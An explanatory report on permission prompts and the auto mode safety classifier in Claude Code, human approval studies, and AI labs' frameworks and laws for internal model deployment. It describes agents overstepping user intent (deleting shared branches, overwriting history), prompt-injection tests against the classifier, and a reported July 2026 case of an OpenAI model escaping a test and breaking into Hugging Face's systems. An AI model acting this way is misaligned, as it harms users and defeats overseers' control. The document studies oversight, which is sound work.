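A developer using a coding agent may answer dozens of permission prompts in a session. Amazon's Brandwine considers these approvals unreliable, and the most direct measurements of them come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. During 2026, Anthropic published figures on how users answered the prompts and compared users with its automated gate, called auto mode. It then made auto mode the default.

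### The prompts and how users escaped them

In its old default setting, Claude Code stopped before it ran most commands, changed a file or used the network. It showed the user the action and waited for them to approve or refuse it. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these prompts, and its August figure was 97%.

As with the boards that reviewed financial firms' technology changes, a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that nobody was reading. Claude Code can write a plan and ask the user to approve it before any work begins. Users evidently do read these plans, since they rejected 39% of them, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some of the gap has nothing to do with danger, because a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wants.

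Plans also give developers more to judge. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) observe in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that most agents' prompts show a raw command on a single line, the least informative form, while plans and previews of file changes are the most informative. A developer can tell at a glance whether they want the login code in a separate module, but it takes them much more effort to work out what a long command will do to their files.

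Many users reduced the prompts' coverage by arranging not to see them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let certain commands run without asking, and Anthropic considers most of these rules broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had chosen to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt was too uninformative to judge (six reports involved both). These numbers don't measure how much more dangerous it is to work without prompts, because nobody knows how many sessions with and without prompts ended without damage.

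Developers' own accounts are more mixed than Anthropic's figures. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said careful reading defeated the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

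Three quarters of the same developers said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Dangerous requests don't always look unusual, so this selective checking can miss some of them. Salerno and colleagues also relied on self-reports from volunteers, and people who believe they read carefully may still miss a dangerous command.

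### How auto mode decides

Auto mode hands most of these decisions to software. As Anthropic described the design in March, each action goes through the following steps:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed in advance. Auto mode suspends the very broad rules that many users had written, since these would let the riskiest commands skip the check.
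2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead too, because the user can review them afterwards with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of each file.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, an AI model that judges the agent's actions. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
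5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, return the decision to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations for those actions. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into approving something. A separate scan looks for hostile instructions in web pages and files that the agent reads, and warns the agent about them.

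In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (unneeded lines of work in a code project). The agent found matching branches on the shared server and tried to delete them. Auto mode would block this deletion because it was irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The danger comes from the gap between what the user requested and what the agent inferred, which a list of forbidden commands could not detect.

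Anthropic tested this design on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions. The quick filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, or about 850 in 10,000. Adding the slower check reduced this to 0.4%, or about 40. But the full system also missed more "overeager" actions, Anthropic's term for those in which an agent goes beyond what its user wanted. Of 52 real cases, the quick filter alone missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%, or about nine.

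With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed. The classifier might do better or worse on those.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to tidy up a proposed code change, for instance, does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It concluded that auto mode was a big improvement for people who had switched prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully read every prompt.

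### The study of 1,053 testers

For its August announcement, Anthropic tested how many people carefully read every permission prompt. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

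Testers refused it 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, which blocked 937, or 89%. It also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the classifier allowed. From these figures one can work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
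| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. A second check would have been useful for the commands the classifier missed, but testers caught only 5.2% of those (6 of 116), compared with 14.6% of the commands the classifier caught.

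The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, whereas the classifier's catch rate did not depend on session length. This is the best direct evidence of approval fatigue with coding agents, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it did not randomize the timing, testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through quickly from the start.

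Fatigue within a session explains only a small part of why testers missed dangerous commands, because they missed about 83% of them when they had just begun. Turan's simulated reviewer caught every dangerous command at first, and its catch rate never fell below 20%. Reducing the number of prompts would therefore help less than in Turan's model. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that running Claude Code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what commands can reach, cuts prompts by 84%. A session with 60 prompts would then have about 10. By the study's figures, that might raise the catch rate from 5% to 17%, which is still poor. The sandbox helps mainly by limiting the damage that missed commands can do.

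Several features of the study probably made people look worse than they would at work. The testers had no stake in the codebase, and some accountability experiments suggest that people check more when they must answer for the result. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% said they were more careful with permissions at work than on personal projects. A developer who knows the project might also recognize that a command targets the live database when a newcomer would not.

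The classifier's score has its own weaknesses. Anthropic does not say how many different dangerous commands it used. If there were only 20, each shown to about 50 testers, the study tested the classifier on 20 problems, not 1,053. The 89% is also hard to judge because Anthropic reports no false-block rate for the study, and the 0.4% from March came from an earlier version on a different set of actions. The rise from 83% caught in March to 89% does not show that the classifier improved, because these commands were "clearly dangerous" while the 52 cases from March were mostly ambiguous.

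None of this is likely to close a gap of 75 percentage points. If real developers were three times as attentive as the testers, they would catch 41%, less than half of what the classifier caught. The study is good evidence that auto mode stops more of the obviously dangerous commands than a typical user does, but weaker evidence about experts who guard systems they know well. Willison (2026), a programmer, accepted that auto mode was better than constant prompts but pointed out that it still missed 11%, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

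### Real sessions and outside tests

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, starting with those that its safety systems had flagged for review from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 means something like deleting rows from a live database, and rated how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an unrequested action rated 7 or higher, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

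This comparison covers real work, which the testers' study does not, but it is weaker evidence of cause and effect. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer projects or better backups. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. For example, 63 sessions with serious harm in each mode would be 6.3% of 1,000 flagged manual sessions but 2.4% of 2,625 flagged auto mode sessions.

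The grading could also favor auto mode. Its classifier's most common mistake was inferring consent that the user had not given. If the grading model made the same mistake, it would have counted some of auto mode's failures as requested by the user and left them out of the 2.4%. However, auto mode sessions tend to run longer without interruption, giving the agent more opportunities to do harm, so a comparison per action might favor auto mode even more.

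Anthropic paid for outside tests too. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, including on a set Anthropic never had access to. Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 720 attacks that hid hostile instructions in material the agent would read, and none succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

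The second result provides little evidence about auto mode's effectiveness, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With permission checks switched off, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, or about two in 2,160 if that average covers the same three models.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, independently compared approval systems on 682 tasks in which an ordinary development request could lead to harm. With six existing systems, including auto mode, between 14.8% and 21.2% of tasks ended in harm. The researchers' own system reduced this to 6.7%. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and judges what the command did before accepting the result. Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's usual classifier with a different AI model, so their figures don't measure the version that Anthropic's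 customers use. Their more general point, that a command's effect depends on the files around it, still holds. A person or classifier that reads only the command can therefore misjudge it, however careful the review.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites older research which found that few phone users paid attention to the permissions apps requested on installation, and that people accepted familiar-looking consent notices out of habit. Agents' permission prompts have the same problem, and they may also leave out the information someone needs to judge an action.

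### Yan's experiment with everyday tasks

An independent experiment from the same month, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), appears to contradict Anthropic's. Yan recruited Americans from outside the software industry and analyzed the results of 113. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks. The other seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

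Yan compared three arrangements. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, an AI model allowed some actions and asked the participant about the rest. In the third, participants wrote four standing rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they chose whether the assistant could act automatically, only after asking, or never.

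| Arrangement | Participants | Overreach blocked | Necessary actions completed | Average prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 59.6% | 94.1% | 18.0 |
| Automated review | 44 | 53.9% | 96.9% | 10.0 |
| User-written rules | 35 | 39.6% | not compared here | 10.9 |

User-written rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for differences between actions, Yan found that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approval of every action and 14.5 points less than automated review, although only the larger difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The problem was that participants rarely settled decisions in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent the decisions back to them as prompts, and they then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Only 15 of the 148 overreach actions that went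 ahead did so automatically.

Yan can't explain why people with rules approved more than people without them. Perhaps the written rules made them feel protected. Participants felt equally in control under all three arrangements, so a firm would not discover from a staff survey that one arrangement gave less protection.

Approval of every action did at least as well as automated review, blocking 59.6% compared with 53.9%. With so few participants, the gap could easily be due to chance. But the result differs greatly from Anthropic's, in which the classifier caught more than six times as much as people did.

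### Why the two studies differ

The meaning of "automated review" explains part of the conflict. Yan's AI reviewer could allow an action or refer it to the participant, but it could not block anything. It referred all seven overreach actions to participants, who then approved 46% of them. Auto mode would have blocked an action instead of referring it. If Yan's reviewer had done the same, it would have stopped all of the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions, including the ride to the airport. The experiment therefore compares different ways of asking people, because even the automated arrangement stopped overreach only when participants rejected it.

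The larger puzzle is why people stopped 59.6% of overreach in one study and 13.6% of dangerous commands in the other.

| | Anthropic's study | Yan's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' job | Coding | Supervising the assistant |
| What the prompt displayed | A command | A plain description |
| Actions to stop | One in a session | 7 of 18 |
| Length | Sometimes more than 50 prompts | 18 actions |

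Session length explains little of the difference between the two groups. Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on their 18 decisions, so they hardly had time to get tired. Anthropic's testers were also fairly fresh early in a session, but even then they caught only about 17%, more than 40 percentage points less than Yan's participants.

The rarity of dangerous prompts probably matters more. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner. In Yan's experiment, 39% of the actions were overreach, so a participant would see one every two or three decisions, but a tester who had already answered 50 harmless prompts faced one dangerous command in 51,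 or about 2%.

Yan's data offer a partial test of this. Under automated review, participants saw only 10 prompts, seven of them overreach, but they blocked no more than participants who saw seven in 18. This suggests that a higher share of bad actions does not always make people more alert, and that making bad actions even more common would not have raised the blocking rate much beyond 60%. Rarity could still have an effect, because both shares are far above the level at which people start to miss a lot.

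Familiar tasks and plain wording are another likely cause. Anyone can understand a request to read their private messages, but understanding a shell command requires expertise and often knowledge of the project. Yan's participants also had nothing else to do, since the instructions described their job as making decisions while the assistant worked. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task, and each prompt interrupted them.

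The two studies also counted different things as failures. Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, whether or not the participant minded it. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action individually, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. The group blocked 68% of the other overreaching actions. Approving a command that would destroy data is harder to defend as a personal preference.

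No experiment has yet separated these causes. One way to do so would be to give developers the same commands in the same codebase, varying only how many were dangerous, and then repeat the test with plain descriptions instead of raw commands. Until someone does this, Anthropic's study is the better guide to how prompts have worked in coding agents, since real prompts are mostly harmless, technical and unwelcome. Yan's experiment indicates what people can do when prompts are few and clear and reviewing them is their main job, though even then they let 40% of the overreach through.

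### The move to auto mode

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview for its Team plan on March 24, 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), and extended it to the individual Pro plan in May. In early June, Anthropic offered it as an opt-in feature to customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft (Anthropic, 2026). Auto mode became generally available on July 10.

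On August 14, a week after publishing the study, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers kept the old default so that their administrators could review the change. Version 2.1.283 removed this difference. It was out by September 28, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described it. In late October, Anthropic began extending the auto mode default to most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

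Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. Organizations with a special configuration for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health data, still start with manual approval. Automated runs with no user present do too, and in these Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged for it beforehand. Before version 2.1.302, some of these runs could start in auto mode, so Anthropic tightened this part of the system while loosening or replacing others.

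Whether the new default loosens control depends on the user. If a quarter of dangerous actions occur in sessions without prompts, and users catch 13.6% of the rest, the old arrangement stops about 10% of all dangerous actions (0.75 × 13.6%). If auto mode catches 89% of the actions it checks, it would stop about 67% of the total even if everyone who had switched off prompts kept them off, and 89% if they all switched to auto mode. For a typical user, the change is a large improvement. A developer who read each command and would have caught 95% of dangerous actions loses a better control, unless they switch back.

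The default applies only to users who had never chosen a setting, so it is also unlikely to reach the people who need it most. Users who had set Claude Code to start without prompts keep that setting, although on some plans they get a one-time offer to change it. Anthropic no longer charges most users for the classifier's work, so for them the safer mode costs no more than the unsafe one.

Anthropic has commercial reasons for wanting fewer interruptions. It reports that customers on its business plans who use auto mode produce about 25% more finished code changes, though heavier users may have been quicker to adopt it. In a company article, *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) says that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. The article also reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block, and presents this as evidence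 that the classifier is useful. Some of those blocks were probably mistakes. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and it warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". By default, the classifier blocks an agent from merging a code change that no human has approved, so a team that relies on peer review keeps it.

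The customers Vorwerck interviewed have put prompts back for a few actions that are hard to take back. A cloud engineer at Gusto leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all coding but reads the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. At Garner Health, the platform team's manager configured auto mode not to approve emails and Slack messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they may not be typical.

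## What company frameworks and laws require before AI is used inside a lab

Auto mode checks an agent's actions one at a time, after someone has decided to use the agent. The company that trained a new AI model is the first to make that decision, often long before the public hears of the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind address this internal deployment in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on the safeguards that dangerous capabilities require. California, New York and the European Union also have rules that touch on it. Most of these frameworks and rules require a company to assess or report the risks but leave approval to the company itself.

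### Why a gate at public release comes too late

An approval gate at release does not cover the weeks or months of internal use that may come before it. If a lab's internal agents carry out 50,000 tasks a day with a new model for 60 days before release, they will have completed three million tasks by the time the model is reviewed. Even a perfect review on the day of release can't undo any harm those tasks caused.

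Each task can also be riskier inside the lab. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. A customer's chatbot can't do these things on the lab's servers. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that a misaligned or compromised internal model could poison the training data of its successors.

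Internal models also change more often than products do. A model might pass a review on Monday, learn from the company's private code on Wednesday and receive permission to start training runs on Friday. A release gives reviewers a fixed version to examine, but internal use has no clear point at which the model needs another review. A rule that requires review before internal use therefore needs to specify which later changes require a new one.

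Such a gate would also miss some dangers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a long-running model had exposed failures that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access while it added tests and monitoring. This is a good reason to start with few users and watch them closely, but it doesn't justify skipping the tests.

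### What must happen before staff can use a new model

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, gives one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the duty of approving "relevant" development and deployment decisions on the basis of risk assessments. The policy does not specify which decisions are relevant or list tests a model must pass before staff can use it.

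The policy is more specific about reporting. It requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and any internal model it considers significantly riskier than those in earlier reports. The relevant risks are high-stakes misalignment, such as a model sabotaging the lab's work, and the automation of research. The report must cover any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide whether "any downstream deployment or development plans" are adequate.

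If a riskier internal model comes into use between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model is riskier. If staff began using the model on June 1 and Anthropic made that determination on June 20, it could publish as late as July 20, seven weeks after use began. The next Risk Report must then discuss whether the decision to deploy still looks reasonable. Anthropic has also introduced a 24-hour check before internal use, but the policy does not mention it.

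OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area. A model with "Critical" capability needs them during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reviews the evidence. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership on whether a model is safe enough to deploy.

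OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out how the company complies with the law in California and the EU. OpenAI may approve a model for further development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework covers internal deployment only "in some cases", and only for risks from circumventing oversight. It would apply to a model that switched off its own monitoring, but apparently not to an employee who used an unreleased model to help design a weapon. OpenAI would have to deal with that employee under the *Preparedness Framework* or its security rules.

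In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

Until September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptably low, only before external release. A revision that month extended the requirement to large-scale internal deployments, but only for models that reach the framework's thresholds for automating AI research.

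| Framework | What must happen before internal use | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A risk assessment, with no fixed list of tests | Responsible Scaling Officer, for relevant decisions |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Safeguards before deployment at High, and already during development at Critical | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Remaining risk must be acceptable, in the cases it covers | As in the *Preparedness Framework* |
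| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A safety case, for large-scale use at its AI research thresholds | A governance body within the company |

All of these approvers work for the company that wants to use the model. They are usually not the engineers who will use it, which provides some of the separation that GAO recommends. But a chief executive who needs to finish the next model before a rival does has much the same interest as the engineers.

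The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked companies whether outsiders had tested their models before broad internal deployment. In its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company answered that all its external evaluations of cyber-offense, scheming (hiding one's real aims) and situational awareness (such as recognizing a test) had come before that deployment. Another answered that its external tests had come afterwards. These are the companies' own answers from July 2025, and they cover only timing, so even the first company may have given staff the model regardless of what the testers found.

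### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched capability levels to required safeguards. Anthropic had to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

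Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second list is stricter and includes controls that would stop even the chief executive from getting around the rules on internal use, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Some commitments to delay remain, and they depend on competitors:

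| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Delay until Anthropic's measures are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
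| A competitor is close behind and has weak safety measures | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the other three and describes the situation where the old promise would have mattered most. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments do not cover, which leaves the decision to its executives at the time.

Anthropic's definition of "highly capable" narrows the commitments further. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling is a demanding test. If models normally gain the equivalent of nine times more computing power in a year, they would have to gain about 81 times. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second test is not met if automation speeds up research but other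 factors cancel out the speedup. Internal agents could therefore do a large share of a lab's research without triggering any commitment to delay.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that one company can't control the total risk. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace of AI development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

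The argument from competition is stronger for long pauses than for short checks. A lab that stopped training for a year might well lose its lead to a rival with worse safeguards, but testing each model for three days before giving it to staff would delay internal use by only those three days. Competition therefore does little to explain why the new policy lacks a fixed test before internal use.

Critics' strongest objection concerns trust. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite points out that the company could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones. The employee also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A commenter replied that Anthropic staff had said "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy did bind the company.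 Both accounts can be true, since a company can reserve the right to change a policy while its staff describe it as fixed, but outsiders who relied on that description still lost a protection they thought they had.

It is less clear how well the old gate would have worked, because a pause that depends on a threshold is only as reliable as the company's decision about whether a model has crossed it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required a documented case about misalignment risks. Anthropic admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

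Earlier revisions had also loosened controls on internal use before Version 3. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced intensive adversarial testing with access controls and monitoring for internal use of models that need its stricter safeguards. It also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. In May 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to withstand, reasoning that few employees could steal a model.

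Other changes in 2026 tightened the policy. Anthropic must now explain in new Risk Reports why it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board. In April, the trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic promised to disclose every redaction in a public report, but it also stopped promising the unredacted version to all staff with regular clearance and now must give it to at least 200 employees.

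### OpenAI's clause on rival releases

In April 2025, OpenAI announced a revised framework under which it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed and that an adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

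Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. The change is smaller than it sounds because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a dangerous model if safeguards reduced its risk to medium or lower.

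The clause makes some sense for public release but much less for internal deployment. If attackers can already download a rival's model that writes computer viruses, blocking the same requests in ChatGPT prevents fewer attacks. But a rival's release doesn't make OpenAI's own agents less likely to leak the company's data or tamper with its code, so it gives OpenAI no reason to weaken the safeguards against that.

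*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review from the time, welcomed the revision for taking misalignment during internal deployment seriously, which the previous version had barely done. But the reviewer found the proposed safeguards against it inadequate. The framework generally did not specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, so the reviewer thought it "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is stronger for internal use, because outsiders can attack a public model's safeguards and publish what they find, but only OpenAI can test the internal ones unless it gives others access.

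In August 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that most of the framework dates from December 2023 and that OpenAI no longer considers it suited to the systems it builds. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to bring together safeguards for training and deployment. The announcement does not mention the clause on rivals.

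Meanwhile, the existing framework remained in use. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, making it the first model the company has placed at that level. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. That would put a gate earlier than internal use. OpenAI called its guidelines early and was still working on a framework to turn them into rules.

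### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, and the EU's AI Act all regulate the developers of the most advanced models. Companies can sign a Code of Practice that sets out how to comply with the EU act. None of these requires a lab to get a regulator's approval before using a model internally.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
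|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Covered explicitly | Covered explicitly | Probably covered when a company puts a system into service for its own use |
| Regular reporting | Quarterly summaries of internal use | Quarterly summaries of internal use | Detailed report when the model goes on the market; before that, mainly a general safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Duty applies throughout the model's life |
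| Outside approval before internal use | None | None | None |

The closest these rules come to an approval gate is requiring companies to approve their own decisions. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to use a model extensively inside the company. Companies that sign the EU Code commit to proceeding only if they determine that a model's systemic risks are acceptable, so OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a procedure for accepting risk. A company whose executive approved every model would formally comply with both rules, although a regulator might later question the reasoning.

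*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Kwon and Casper, identifies three kinds of gap, one of which is uncertainty about what the rules cover. The state laws do not define "extensively", so a lab could argue that 50 engineers using a model for two weeks is not extensive use. The EU exempts systems that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. A lab might try to claim that exemption for an agent that runs its experiments, even if the same agent also writes code for its products.

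The timing of quarterly summaries leaves another gap. If a lab begins using a model on January 5 and releases it on March 1, a summary sent at the end of March would reach the state after both the internal use it describes and the public release. The state laws also do not define which changes to a model require a new disclosure between reports. Under the EU Code, a company must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but the company decides what counts as material.

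The third gap is that regulators depend on the companies for information. Both states receive summaries of risk assessments without the underlying test results, and neither can independently verify the summaries. Unlike California, New York requires developers to register, so it at least knows which companies should be reporting. California's law protects covered employees who report problems, but New York's does not. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators demand a company's code, data and models, but they could penalize the company only for an external release.

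Charnock and colleagues add that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what a company should disclose about internal use. They suggest that companies report how long agents work without human direction, who has access to them, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They would also include publicly available models that do sensitive work inside the lab, which a definition limited to unreleased models would miss. This is sensible because releasing a model to customers does not remove its access to the lab's training systems.

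Disclosure carries risks, since reporting a sudden shift of computing power to internal agents could reveal a company's plans and push competitors to automate faster. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries and giving the details only to regulators or trusted outsiders. Regulators would then learn more, but they would still have no power to stop a model before staff used it.

### Outside assessment and its limits

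Outsiders can check a lab's reports about itself if the lab gives them access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk using internal documents and Anthropic's answers to its questions. David Rein of METR also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and, according to Charnock and colleagues, found several new vulnerabilities, which reading the policy would not have revealed.

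OpenAI began a similar arrangement in November 2026. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors of the company's safeguards, monitoring and model alignment. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The protocols cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and the timing of publication.

These assessments rarely come early enough to serve as a gate. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers receive a Risk Report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and within a week of the board receiving it. Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days, and hopes that future outside reviews will be finished before the board's review. The policy requires an outside review only if the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions,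 or if the trust requests one.

Labs can also decide whether to take part. METR let the four labs in its 2026 pilot assessment withdraw silently. This option probably makes it easier to recruit labs and persuade them to share confidential material. But a lab could also use it to leave when the findings are bad, and the public wouldn't learn that it had left.

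## Anthropic's 24-hour check before internal use

In February 2026, a team at Anthropic tested a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, for a day before the company let staff use it in their coding agents. Anthropic later decided not to release the model generally, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company has since published an account of the test, including what the test missed.

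### How the check worked

With earlier models, Anthropic let staff use a snapshot, a version saved during training, as soon as the company judged it ready based on ongoing tests. Staff could connect early snapshots to coding agents that work with little supervision, such as in auto mode. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, unusually large gains in capability during training made the company more worried about a misaligned model acting against it from inside its systems.

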